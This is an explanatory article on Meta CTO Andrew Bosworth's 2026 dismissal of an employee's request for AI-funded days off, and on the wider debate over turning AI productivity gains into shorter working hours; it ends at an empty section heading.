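# Andrew Bosworth's "very dumb" remark at Meta and the dispute over time saved by AI

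## What the employee asked and what Bosworth answered

In July 2026 a Meta employee asked the company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, whether staff's productivity gains from AI could turn into more time off. The employee had in mind Meta Days, extra days off that the company introduced during the pandemic and ended after 2022. Bosworth told the employee to stop asking about them, called it "very dumb", and said he hoped staff would put their extra time into making more for users. The press reported the exchange in August, and several outlets treated it as a test of who should benefit when AI makes work faster.

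Any employer whose staff get more done per hour with AI can produce more with the same people, give them some of the time back, or employ fewer of them. People who favour different options disagree partly about values and partly about facts: how many hours AI saves in practice, whether the extra output is useful to customers, and how much a firm loses when its staff work less.

### Bosworth's position at Meta

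Bosworth, whom colleagues call Boz, has worked at the company since 2006 and became chief technology officer in 2022, according to PYMNTS's *Meta CTO Leads Efforts to Equip Workforce With AI Tools*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report of 24 March 2026. He has also run Meta's metaverse business, which covers virtual reality and shared virtual worlds. In March 2026 he took charge of "AI for Work", an initiative to get employees across the company using AI tools, and of a new organisation that supports the teams building Meta's large language models. In a post on X on 24 March, he compared the tools to a "secret superpower" and wrote that he wanted people in every role to feel as he did when he first learned to code as a teenager. He was still chief technology officer in December 2026, according to EconoTimes's *Meta CTO Says Apple’s AI Challenges Could Invite Cooperation*.

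The employee therefore put the question to the executive whose job was to produce the gains. Staff had little freedom to ignore the tools. Semafor reported in *Meta ramps up AI adoption push* (2026) that Meta counts AI use in performance reviews and wanted to remove layers of management and speed up work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, had told investors in January that the company was investing in AI tools so that individuals could "get more done". The employee assumed the promised gain would come and asked what would happen to it.

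Bosworth had been sceptical of workplace benefits for some years. *Meta’s CTO bemoans the company’s philanthropy and perks as distractions* (Williams, 2023) describes a post on Bosworth's personal blog in which he looked back fondly on Facebook's start-up days, when time and money were short, and argued that perks and philanthropy can "create drag" on a company. *Meta’s CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that he holds stock options that could earn him up to $921 million if Meta reaches a valuation of $9 trillion by 2031.

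### The exchange in July 2026

Bosworth made the remarks in early July, when an employee asked about a perk on a question-and-answer call. On a similar call on 2 June, a few weeks after Meta laid off about 8,000 people, he had said that morale was close to its worst in the company's 20 years, as The Dallas Express reported in *Meta CTO* (2026). Meta had by then restored some perks, including bigger budgets for travel, events and office snacks, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Vibes Are Off'*.

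The employee asked whether the productivity gains from AI could go toward more time off, and specifically whether Meta could bring back Meta Days. Bosworth acknowledged that working at Meta was not easy, but said its people were doing the most exciting thing on the planet and should put the time they saved into building more for users. This part of the answer comes from two Chinese retellings, 凤凰网's *AI会让假期增多？* (2026) and 新浪网's *Meta CTO：AI提升的效率应投入产品开发，而非增加休假* (2026). Bosworth hoped that staff would do "even more and cooler stuff" for the billions of people who use Meta's products every day. "I get an extra hour," he said, then asked whether the employee knew what he did with it and answered, "I put it into that."

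Bosworth then told the employee that he did not mean to give them a hard time, but added, "Stop asking about Meta Days. It's very dumb." He suggested that the employee go home and describe to their parents someone who asks for more days off at every chance to talk to the boss. "Ask your parents what they think of that as a career strategy," he said. TechRadar's *Meta chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth says AI productivity gains should now* quotes this remark at greatest length.

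Bosworth later apologized for coming down "too hard" on the employee, but he did not change his answer. He added that he took the question to be "tongue-in-cheek". If he was right, the employee may have been joking about a benefit that everyone knew was gone. The published accounts do not quote the employee, so Bosworth's reading is the only evidence of what the employee meant.

The accounts differ over the order of his remarks. The Next Web and TechSpot put "very dumb" first and the extra hour after it, which makes the dismissal look like his immediate reaction. TechRadar and both Chinese retellings put the passage about products first, and this section follows that order. News articles may not keep to the order of a conversation, so neither version settles which remark came first. Either way, Bosworth gave two separate replies. He wanted saved time to go into products, and he thought the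 habit of asking would not help an employee's career.

Bosworth said "It's very dumb" in his second reply, referring to asking about Meta Days. In the sentence before, he said to stop asking about them, and his accompanying remark about parents also ridiculed the asking. He did not call his staff or vacation in general dumb. Some coverage missed this distinction. A summary line at the top of TechRadar's article says he called employees who ask for extra vacation "very dumb", although the body of the article quotes him correctly. Reports also often get the date of the remark wrong. The articles appeared between 8 and 10 August, but Bosworth spoke about a month earlier.

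The five outlets that repeat these quotations all took them from a single report by Business Insider, which relied on three people who were on the call. Their agreement therefore adds no evidence beyond those three witnesses. Three witnesses are still a reasonable basis for a few short sentences, and Meta has not disputed the quotations. 凤凰网 wrote on 8 August that the company had not yet commented, and 新浪网, republishing an article by the technology site IT Home, wrote a day later that Meta had declined to comment.

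Both the employee and Bosworth spoke as if AI had produced a gain to be shared, but neither, as far as the reports show, said how much time it was saving at Meta. The company's leadership had mixed views of the tools that summer. In the first days of July, Zuckerberg told a staff meeting that Meta's AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing code, had not advanced as quickly as the leadership expected. The News International's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg admits AI strategy 'miscalculated' after 8,000 layoffs* (2026) bases this account on a recording that Reuters heard.

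### Meta Days and the same question in 2022

Staff had put the question to the company's leadership before. On 30 June 2022 Zuckerberg held one of Meta's weekly question-and-answer sessions. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz (2022) explained in *The Scoop #17* how these worked. Employees posted questions on Workplace, the company's internal version of Facebook, and voted for the ones they wanted answered, and Zuckerberg took a selection. The Verge obtained a recording of the session, so the evidence for what Zuckerberg said is firmer than that for Bosworth's words four years later.

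In the first prerecorded question, an employee who introduced himself as Gary from Chicago asked whether Meta Days would continue in 2023. Zuckerberg had just told staff that he expected one of the worst downturns in recent history. He had frozen hiring in many areas, and TikTok was drawing users' attention away from Facebook and Instagram. "Um… all right," he began, visibly frustrated, and said that given his tone so far, "you can probably imagine what my reaction to this is." Meta Days did not continue into 2023. In the same session, he said that a number of people at the company probably shouldn't be there, and that he could accept it if higher expectations led some of them to leave.

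Zuckerberg's irritation had partly built up over time. Orosz spoke to nearly a dozen people at Meta, and several said Zuckerberg had held back for about two years when staff asked things like why they could not work four days a week. They also thought the press had made too much of one fragment of a long live answer. The same caution applies to Bosworth's remarks, because only a handful of sentences from the call became public and few outsiders heard the rest.

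The two exchanges were similar in tone and in the benefit at stake, but the employees had different reasons for asking. In 2022, when Meta was short of money and confidence, the employee asked it to keep a benefit it already gave. In 2026, the employee suggested that Meta could give people a few days off without losing output if AI let them do the same work in less time.

Sources differ on when the extra days began. The Independent's *‘Visibly frustrated’ Mark Zuckerberg responds to staff questions about extra vacation days* dates them to March 2020, when much of the world was shutting down, and says they were meant to boost morale. The Verge says only that Meta Days were introduced during the pandemic. It separately reports that when the lockdowns began, Facebook gave employees extra time off, a $1,000 bonus and a blanket grade of "exceeds expectations" in their performance reviews. NZ Herald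 reports that in 2020 Zuckerberg gave staff the whole week of Thanksgiving off and three additional days of paid leave under the name "Meta Leave".

Reports from the time support part of this last version. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg is giving Facebook employees the whole of Thanksgiving week off* describes a late October 2020 email granting three extra days off, including to workers outside the United States. International Business Times quoted Zuckerberg as writing in the memo that he wanted "to give as many people as possible a break". Thanksgiving falls on a Thursday in the United States and many firms also close on the Friday, so three more days make a full week off. NZ Herald most likely counted the same three days twice.

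The name "Meta Days" cannot date from 2020, because the company was called Facebook until October 2021. Most likely, Facebook gave time off in several forms from the spring of 2020, the three days at Thanksgiving were the first with a firm date and number, and such days came to be called "Meta Days" after the company changed its name. How many there were in a normal year is uncertain, and the accounts from 2026 give the number only as a few.

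### What a few days off would cost

One unnamed person told Business Insider that Meta gives its employees four weeks of paid vacation a year, public holidays, and two "choice days", which replaced Meta Days and can be taken at any time. Other sources give similar figures. Built In Chicago's *Benefits at Meta* lists 21 days of paid time off, and NZ Herald reported 21 vacation days and 11 company holidays for most American offices in 2022, with sick days as needed. Subtracting 20 vacation days, 11 holidays and two choice days from 260 weekdays leaves about 227 working days a year, before any sick leave.

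Whether Meta could offer more depends on how a gain in productivity translates into time. Productivity here means output per hour worked, which can rise without anyone working less. It differs from a time saving, which is the number of hours AI cuts from a task, however people then use those hours.

Suppose productivity rises by a fraction g, so each hour of work produces 1 + g times as much as before. The employer can use the gain in four ways, or combine them.

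- **More output.** Everyone works the same hours, and output rises by g.
- **Time off.** Output stays where it was, and everyone works fewer hours at the same pay.
- **Higher pay.** Output rises by g, and hourly pay can rise by as much before labour costs more per unit of output. This works only if the firm can sell the extra output at the old price.
- **Fewer staff.** Output stays where it was, and a smaller workforce produces it in the same hours per person.

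Output equals productivity multiplied by hours, so workers who become more productive can take time off without producing less. If productivity rises by a fraction g, hours can fall to 1/(1 + g) of their old level, a reduction of 1 − 1/(1 + g), or g/(1 + g). This is always smaller than g because the remaining hours have to make up for the ones removed. The difference is negligible for small gains but grows with g. If productivity doubles, a gain of 100%, people can cut their hours by only half.

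Applied to 227 working days, the formula gives these results:

| Gain in productivity (g) | Possible cut in hours, g/(1 + g) | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 4.8% | 10.8 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 20.6 |
| 25% | 20.0% | 45.4 |

A 5% gain would allow about 11 days off a year with no loss of output. The last row shows a four-day week, with a fifth fewer hours at unchanged pay, which would require a 25% gain.

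Meta Days were a much smaller matter. Three days, used here as an illustration because Meta granted that many at Thanksgiving in 2020, are 1.3% of 227 days, so a productivity gain of just over 1.3% would cover them. If productivity rose by 5% and everyone took three more days off, output would still grow by about 3.6%, so the days would use up a little over a quarter of the gain. They would use up less if Meta withdrew the two choice days in return, since staff would then have only one more day off than they do now.

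The same 1.3% can look larger to a big employer. Meta's layoffs of 8,000 people, about a tenth of its workforce, imply that roughly 72,000 employees remained. If each of them saved three days a year, the total would be 216,000 working days, about as many as 950 people work in a year.

The formula for time off also gives the possible cut in staff. With a gain of 5%, a department of 1,000 people could produce its old output with 952. Total hours fall by 4.8% whether the employer chooses time off or a smaller workforce. With time off, all 1,000 people work about 11 days less each and the wage bill stays the same. With a smaller workforce, 48 people lose their jobs, the other 952 work as long as before, and the wage bill falls by 4.8%.

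The same calculation can be applied to Bosworth's extra hour, although he did not say how often he gained one. An hour saved in each 40-hour week is 2.5% of working time, or nearly six days a year. An hour saved every day would be an eighth of working time, or about 28 days a year. Both figures assume that the saving applies to a person's whole job and that no new work, such as checking the AI's output, reduces it. The calculation for days off also assumes that someone who is away for a day produces one day's worth less. Days off would reduce output by less than the table implies if better-rested people get more done in their remaining hours, and by more if colleagues have to wait for someone who is away.

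## The case for making more products

Bosworth defended his answer in only a few sentences, but there is a serious argument for it. He spoke about Meta's users and the value of the work. Meta's products reach billions of people, so an hour spent improving them may do more good than an hour off does for one employee. If the work is worth doing, staff also have a reason of their own to do more of it. Two other arguments do not appear in his reported remarks. Rivals have the same kind of AI tools and will use them to build faster, a worry Zuckerberg has described. Meta also already pays its staff for their working hours and buys the tools that make those hours more productive, a point any employer could make.

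### Small improvements for billions of users

Once engineers have built a feature, giving it to one more user costs very little. If an hour of work brings each of N users an average benefit b, the total benefit is N × b, and at Meta N is very large. Zuckerberg told investors on 29 July that 3.6 billion people use at least one of the company's apps each day, according to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). A change that saved each of them one second a day would save a million hours a day, far more than an employee gains from an afternoon off.

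Real improvements are harder to make. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said on the same call that the company's largest single improvement so far to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Instagram has 2 billion daily users, so even if each opened the app only once a day, the change would add 3 million sessions a day. If Meta's advertising revenue rose by the same 0.15%, which Li did not claim, the company would earn about $89 million more each quarter.

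A record release is a poor guide to the value of an ordinary hour, though. Plenty of work at any large company never changes anything for users, and staff who lose a few days in a year will usually drop their least important tasks first. Average revenue per employee is misleading for the same reason. Meta took in $60.8 billion in the second quarter with about 75,000 employees, including roughly 8,000 it was laying off, which works out to about $13,000 per employee per working day. But most of that money came from products that would have kept running if any one of those employees had missed a day.

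The benefit b can also be zero or negative. Li cited sessions and time spent, which show that people use the apps more. Someone who opens Instagram more often may enjoy it more or may find it harder to put down. Li also warned investors that youth-related trials in the United States could cost the company heavily. More use may be enough for shareholders, but Bosworth talked about doing more for users, so his argument holds only if they end up better off.

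### Rivals who build faster

A firm that uses a productivity gain to give employees time off produces as much as before, but it can fall behind a rival that uses the same gain to make more products. Better products attract users and bring in revenue, which pays for further improvements, so the gap may widen each year.

Meta's leaders had this fear in early 2026. Zuckerberg told staff at a July meeting that, when he began planning the company's restructuring in January and February, "our top people" worried that Meta would not "move fast enough to adapt". He also said that AI agents had developed more slowly than expected, according to a Reuters account quoted in *Zuckerberg ‘Admits’ Meta’s Layoffs Were Ineffective* (Marneedi, 2026). Investors press for speed as well. On the July call, a Bank of America analyst asked whether Wall Street would see an increase in "product velocity".

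How far a firm would fall behind its rivals depends on how much time off it gives. Suppose two firms start with equally good products, full-time staff improve them by 10% a year, and the rate of improvement is proportional to hours worked. If one firm gives three extra days off a year, about 1.3% of working time, its products improve by 9.87% a year, and after ten years the other firm's products are about 1.2% better. If it instead adopts a four-day week, cutting hours by a fifth, its products improve by 8% a year, and after ten years the other firm's are about 20% better. Competition is therefore a much better reason to refuse a four-day week than to refuse Meta Days.

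Even a small lead can matter when people join whichever app their friends already use. But if every company reinvests its gains, none pulls ahead. Users still get better products, while staff at each company spend some of their hours just offsetting the work done at the others.

### What a salary pays for

Employers rarely shorten the workday when they buy their staff better machines. An accountant with a faster computer still works until the end of the day, and the firm gets more accounts done. Meta can treat its AI tools the same way.

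Li named the cost of other companies' AI among the main reasons Meta's total expenses rose by 55% in a year, to $42 billion for the quarter. AI companies usually charge by the token, a unit of text about four characters long. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reported that staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. At $5 per million tokens, the price Munis gives for the cheapest version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, those tokens would cost $300 million, or roughly $4,000 per employee. The true bill may have been quite different, since Meta may have negotiated discounts and used other models.

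The comparison with the accountant works less well for people without set hours. Many salaried professionals get no extra pay for working late. If their employer expects them to finish a job however long it takes, they can fairly ask for some benefit when it takes less time. Staff also help create the gain by learning the tools and changing how they work. The Next Web reports that Meta told employees who survived the layoffs to train their AI replacements and installed keystroke-tracking software on their laptops. If so, the employees who use the tools are also helping to improve them.

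Meta pays for the tools, which gives it a reason to think it may keep the gain from them. That does not settle whether it should keep all of the gain, because employers provide many benefits they do not owe, and Meta had just restored some perks. The employee asked for days off as a benefit of this kind and, as far as the reports show, did not claim a right to them.

### Bosworth's own extra hour

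Bosworth appealed to what employees care about when he claimed, as 凤凰网 reported, that Meta's staff do the most exciting work on the planet. Someone who believes in a product may well want to spend a spare hour on it, and Bosworth offered himself as an example.

His example shows that some people would choose to work more, which does not justify requiring it of everyone else. Enthusiasts can still work on an optional day off, but if the company does not offer one, colleagues cannot take the day to care for a sick parent or go on holiday. But if managers promote the people who never use optional leave, others will feel they have to give it up too.

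Bosworth's stock options also give him far more to gain from extra work than most of his listeners have. Meta pays many of its employees partly in stock, so they also benefit when their work makes the company more valuable, but by much less. An employee whose shares would be worth $300,000 at the valuation that earns Bosworth his full $921 million has about a three-thousandth as much at stake. Bosworth also directs other people's work, so he profits from their extra hours as well as his own.

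This makes his personal choice weak evidence of what an ordinary employee would choose to do with the same hour, but it doesn't make his points about users or rivals false.

### The career advice

When Bosworth told the employee to ask their parents about their "career strategy", he was giving advice on how to get ahead. The advice may have been sound, since Meta had laid off about a tenth of its workforce weeks before and few people there would have gained by seeming to want less work.

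A reasonable request can still annoy the person who decides on promotions. Asking for a raise or reporting a fault in a colleague's work carries the same kind of risk. Executives' dislike of the question about Meta Days may make asking it bad for a career, but it is not evidence that the days off are a bad idea. TechRadar also quotes Bosworth as describing someone who raises the subject "every time" they talk to the boss, and the reports do not show whether this employee had asked before.

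### The 2023 essay on perks

Bosworth's impatience with the question fits an argument he had made three years earlier. In "Focus", the blog post that Williams describes, he argued that a company's perks, charitable programmes and minor product features may each look worthwhile. But there are hundreds of them, he wrote, and they "collectively add up negatively" because they take people and money away from the main products. He said they accumulate as more employees ask for them and the company becomes rich enough to agree without giving up anything obvious, until it stops saying no. An executive who believes this has a reason to discourage such requests as well as refuse them.

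Bosworth wrote that he probably worked 120 hours a week in Facebook's early years, and he was glad the company now had enough staff for people to get a good night's sleep most of the time. But he missed the focus that came from having too little time and money for anything inessential. The post appeared a few months after Meta laid off about 11,000 people. Bosworth had recently complained in an internal message that the company had "solved too many problems by adding headcount".

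Benefits that each pass a cost test can add up to a loss only if the test leaves out some of the costs of each. For a charitable programme, those might include managers' attention and a team to keep it going. Days off need little administration, and their main cost, lost working time, is easy to count, so Bosworth's argument is weaker against Meta Days than against the programmes he wrote about. Williams objected more broadly that perks help people feel supported by their company, and that something many employees are asking for is probably worth paying for.

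The essay is also in tension with Bosworth's hope for "even more and cooler stuff". He had warned that small features that are each useful to a few people can together clutter a product and slow down the team that maintains it. If staff spend their saved hours on such features, they add to the problem he described. He could answer that he wants the hours to go into the main products, but then the number of things a team releases is a poor measure of how well it has used its time.

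### How Meta puts the view into practice

Zuckerberg made much the same case to investors a few weeks after Bosworth's call with staff. He said that AI was helping Meta's teams "ship faster", meaning release products sooner. His examples were Instants, a new Instagram product, and two separate apps, Forum for Facebook's groups and Seller for its marketplace. He expected new apps to become much easier to release, so Meta planned to build more of them and use its recommendation systems to find people who would like them. Li added that the company had increased the number of launches from AI agents working on its ranking systems.

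Neither of them told investors how long the new apps would have taken without AI. Zuckerberg was more optimistic on the call than he had been with staff at the start of the month, but the two accounts are compatible, since tools can speed up work and still fall short of a forecast. He had good reason to stress the gains to investors. Meta's operating profit had fallen by 8% in a year, partly because of legal charges and severance pay, and it expected capital spending of between $130 billion and $145 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Meta needs more revenue to support that spending, and giving employees days off does not directly produce any.

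Meta had already set its staff very high targets. In 2025 Vishal Shah, then the vice president in charge of its metaverse products, told his staff in an internal message to "Think 5X, not 5%". 404 Media published the message in *Meta Tells Workers Building Metaverse to Use AI to ‘Go 5x Faster’*. Shah wanted AI to become "a habit, not a novelty", and expected even designers and product managers to build prototypes and fix bugs themselves. He also expected teams to get feedback on their ideas within hours instead of weeks. The message is not evidence that anyone reached the goal.

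If staff had become five times as productive, Meta could have given them a few days off and kept nearly all of the gain. They could have produced their old output in one day a week. With three extra days off a year, output would still have been about 4.93 times its old level.

Bosworth could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. When an hour of work produces five times as much, a person who takes an hour off gives up five times as much output. Economists call this the substitution effect. It competes with the income effect, in which people can take more time off because they can get what they want in fewer hours. For employees, though, the substitution effect depends on what they earn. If their pay stays the same, an extra hour of work produces five times as much for Meta but earns them no more than before.

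Bonuses and stock can close some of that gap. Janelle Gale, Meta's head of human resources, told staff in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" for 2026, Munis reported, citing Business Insider. In January 2026 Meta changed its performance reviews so that the highest performers could earn bonuses of 200% or more. These rewards go to people who use AI to produce results the company values. An employee who used AI to finish the same work sooner and then went home would have no obvious claim to them.

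Impact is harder to measure than use. The figure of 60 trillion tokens came from a leaderboard built by a Meta employee. It ranked the company's 250 heaviest users of AI and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it, and Meta said it had not asked for this. A user's total can rise without any benefit to the people who use Meta's products.

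Bosworth said that his best engineer's tokens cost as much as the engineer's salary, but that the engineer was "5x to 10x more productive". He called this "easy money". Because the tokens double the engineer's cost, output per dollar would rise by a factor of 2.5 to 5. But the estimate covers one exceptional person, and Bosworth did not explain how he had measured it.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, has similar expectations. In March 2026 he said he could imagine giving each engineer tokens worth about half their base pay so that they could be "amplified 10 times". He later said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. He was talking about how much engineers could produce and did not say they should work longer hours. Huang has a commercial interest in heavy AI use because Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on.

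### Sam Altman on work and leisure

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told Morse in an interview for the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July 2026 that he did not expect AI to give people more leisure (Morse, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Technology had long promised this, he said, but "we never get the promise of the four-hour workweek at mass scale". He thought people would be "much busier than we thought" even with superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. They would complain about being busy, he said, but "secretly we're going to be happy".

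The press made these remarks sound more sweeping than they were. TechRadar's *Feeling stressed and overworked?* summed them up as a claim that people just love to work, but Altman's quoted words do not include that phrase. Its headline also says he ruled out a four-day week, but the quotation is about a four-hour week. ¡Hola! (2026) quotes more of his sentence about the promise of leisure, including the words "it has gone in that direction". Altman therefore accepted that technology had already given people more free time, but doubted that AI would bring work close to an end.

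Altman gave reasons that support different conclusions. "We always want more," he said, and TechSpot also reports his view that people have a real desire to create things and feel useful. If he is right about that, extra work gives people things they value, as Bosworth hopes. But Altman also called it "a relative game", in which people care how they compare with others. When everyone works longer to get ahead, nobody's relative position improves, and they might all be happier if they agreed to work less.

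TechSpot objected that Altman seemed to assume everyone has a satisfying and creative career. It said people in monotonous jobs would surely take shorter hours at the same pay. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to*, argued that AI is already making employees work harder and burning them out. Other business leaders expect AI to reduce the need for paid work. According to The Next Web, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos thinks AI will allow households to live on one income again.

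Altman's claim about secret happiness is also hard to test, because he expects people to complain whether or not they are happy. Employers could learn more by letting staff choose between extra pay and extra time off. Bosworth's answer in July didn't offer Meta's employees that choice.

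## The case for giving workers time off

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the law to push employers toward time off. In 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that when AI makes a worker more productive, the employer should give the worker a 32-hour week "instead of throwing you out on the street", as Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025) reported. According to Futurism's *Bernie Bump* (2025), Sanders also said in the interview that people could spend the time with family and friends, on education, or on "whatever the hell you want to do". He wanted technology to improve workers' lives as well as those of executives and owners.

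### The 32-hour-week bill

On 8 September 2026 Sanders and Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, reintroduced the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, which Takano first proposed in 2021. It would amend the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which requires employers to pay covered staff time and a half for hours beyond 40 a week. Sataua (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring* that employers could still schedule longer weeks. However, overtime would start at 32 hours within about four years.

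The U.S. Senate's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* (2024), an earlier version of the bill, would lower the overtime threshold to 38 hours at least 180 days after becoming law, then to 36, 34 and 32 hours at yearly intervals. Employers would also owe time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve. They could not cut anyone's weekly pay or benefits because of the change.

Suppose someone earns W for a 40-hour week. If the week is cut to 32 hours for the same pay, the hourly rate rises by 25%, to W/32. An employer who still wanted 40 hours would have to pay for eight hours of overtime at one and a half times the new rate, or 0.375W. A 40-hour week would then cost 37.5% more than before, which gives the employer a strong reason to limit the week to 32 hours.

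To pay a 40-hour week's wage for 32 hours without losing output, an employer needs a 25% gain in productivity. *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026), from Representative Mark Takano's office, puts the rise in American productivity since 1979 at 93.2%, or about 1.4% a year. At that pace, a 25% gain takes about 16 years, four times as long as the bill's phase-in. Sanders expects AI to speed up productivity growth, but the bill's 2024 text does not mention AI, and its timetable would apply whether or not the gains came. Supporters can answer that many firms in four-day-week trials maintained their output without waiting for new technology.

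The bill would do little for Meta's engineers. It covers only "nonexempt" employees, those with a legal right to overtime pay, and most well-paid professionals are exempt. Only 8% of full-time salaried workers qualify based on salary alone, according to *Sanders, Takano Introduce Legislation to Expand Overtime Pay*, a release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. The release describes a separate bill that would raise the salary limit in steps to perhaps $98,000 by 2030, still well below what Meta typically pays an engineer. TechSpot contrasted Bosworth's answer with Sanders's view, but neither bill would likely give the employee who asked about Meta Days extra time off.

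### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The best-known forecast of much shorter hours comes from *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which the British economist John Maynard Keynes wrote at the start of the Depression. Keynes reasoned that if capital grew by 2% a year and technical efficiency by more than 1%, living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, provided there were no major wars and no large increase in population.

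He then distinguished absolute needs, such as food and shelter, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because they want to be above others. Growth could satisfy the absolute needs, but the relative ones might never be satisfied. Once the absolute needs were met, he thought, most people would turn their energy to things other than making money.

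Keynes thought the habit of work ran so deep that everybody would still need to do a little to be content, and that people would share out what remained in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week". He also used the term "technological unemployment" for what happens when machines save labour faster than employers find new uses for it, which he considered a passing problem.

*Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) compared Keynes's forecast with American data. Output per person was on course to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029, as Keynes had hoped. The average working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, but then levelled off and was 38.5 hours in 2012.

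If a 38.5-hour week produces eight times the output per person of 1929, a 15-hour week would produce roughly 8 × 15/38.5, or 3.1 times the 1929 level. This assumes that the same share of people work and that every hour is equally productive. On those assumptions, Americans could have chosen Keynes's 15-hour week and still had an average living standard about three times that of his day.

Friedman, an economist at Harvard, thinks the most important reason the workweek stopped shrinking is that growth in average income did not reach most families. Median family income rose by 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973 but by only 0.3% a year from then until 2012, and the week stopped shrinking at about the time that income growth slowed. A family whose income barely grows has little extra income to give up for more time off. Friedman adds that people get used to what they have, compare themselves with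 others, and need new goods once everyone else has them, as happened with telephones and cars. He doubts that more pleasant jobs explain the change, because Americans had been leaving farms and dangerous factories long before the 1970s.

The timing fits, but inequality also widened in other rich countries, and some of them kept cutting hours. Schor (2025), a sociologist at Boston College who studies working time, told a Senate committee that the United States had used less than 8% of its productivity growth since 1973 to reduce hours. Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and France had used 25% to 38%, and Britain 13%. Different laws and stronger unions probably explain part of the difference. Slow growth in the median income also cannot explain why highly paid engineers work long hours. Interesting work and Keynes's relative needs, which resemble the "relative game" Sam Altman described, are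 more plausible reasons.

### Proposals since the arrival of AI

Schor argues that AI is a reason to start cutting hours again. In 2026 she estimated, according to Sataua, that productivity gains from AI could let 35 million American workers, 28% of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week within a decade. She doubts that employers will act without government help, and told the senators that most companies can introduce AI without consulting their workers or sharing the gains with them.

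Some union campaigners want shorter hours to be labour's main demand on AI. Vishal Reddy, who negotiates for nursing-home workers and directs WorkFour, a campaign for the 32-hour week, argues for this in *Labor's Answer to A.I.?*, published by Labor Notes. He thinks unions have relied too much on defensive demands such as consultation and retraining. Australian unions also want AI's gains to bring shorter hours instead of redundancies, and People Matters reports growing discussion there of a three-day week.

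OpenAI's policy proposals of April 2026 include trials of a 32-hour week. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists "efficiency dividends for workers", which would turn gains from AI into better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours. The full paper, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*, suggests incentives for employers and unions to run temporary trials without loss of pay, while keeping output and service constant. The hours saved could then become a permanent shorter week, "bankable paid time off", or both.

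Bankable time off is close to what the Meta employee asked for. But OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and they do not commit the company to shorter hours for its own staff. Less than four months later, Altman forecast that AI would not bring more leisure, which also makes the proposal look less like a plan, although a company can recommend a policy that its chief executive does not expect to have much effect.

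### Who has earned the gain

Senator Bernie Sanders argues mainly from fairness. Takano's office compares a 93.2% rise in productivity since 1979 with a 33.7% rise in wages. *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, issued by Sanders's office the same day, claims that wages are lower than they were 53 years ago. The two statements probably use different measures. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), an earlier report by Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee, uses average weekly earnings since 1973, a measure that also falls when people work fewer hours. Pay has lagged well behind productivity on either measure.

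AI strengthens workers' claim to time off because they help make it useful and some of them may lose their jobs to it. The Senate staff report estimates that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff got that number by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines could do, which is a poor basis for any particular figure, and they acknowledge the method's limits. That year's layoffs gave Meta's employees more direct evidence of the risk.

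However, extra days off are an odd way to compensate people for that risk, because they go to employees who keep their jobs. Someone who loses a job would benefit more from severance pay, retraining or a long notice period.

Another reply is that the gains need not stay within the firm. If competitors also use AI, they may cut prices to win customers, which would benefit people whose own work AI barely speeds up. A bus driver, for example, would benefit from lower prices but not from a day off at Meta. Schor's own estimate implies that 72% of the workforce would not have a shorter week after ten years.

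This is a good reply in most industries, but Meta's apps are already free. Users can gain only if the apps get better, and advertisers only if ads get cheaper or work better. Otherwise the gain goes to shareholders.

### What another day is worth

Keynes's two kinds of need support an argument for time off that does not depend on who deserves the gain. People buy the things they need most first, so each addition to a high salary tends to matter less than the one before. The same is true of product features, if users care less about a company's hundredth than its tenth. A day with a small child or a sick parent does not lose value in this way. According to Meeropol (2026), 13% of the people in Schor's studies of four-day weeks said no amount of money would get them back to five days. Survey respondents may overstate this, and the other 87% would evidently go back for some amount of money.

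Meta's engineers can already choose time over money by taking a less demanding job for lower pay or saving enough to retire early. If they stay, the reply goes, they must prefer the pay and the work to the time. There is some evidence that workers do give up pay for time. A study by the economist Daniel Hamermesh and a co-author found that people who work four days a week accept lower wages for the schedule, although this penalty has shrunk. Workers' preferences and the daily costs of going to work explained these schedules better than employers' production costs did.

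But the same study found four-day weeks more common among younger and less educated people, and in restaurants, health care, policing and firefighting. An engineer has fewer ways to trade a little pay for time off. Few employers let staff give up 1.3% of their salary for three days off while keeping the same projects, colleagues and promotion prospects, and changing jobs to get those three days would make no sense.

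Anyone who asks for fewer hours may also look less committed than their colleagues, which was the point of Bosworth's advice about career strategy. When a whole company closes, as Facebook did for Thanksgiving week in 2020, nobody has to take that risk to get time off. So although the option of leaving is a strong reason not to pity Meta's engineers, it is a weak argument against giving everyone the same few days off.

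### Sharing work instead of cutting jobs

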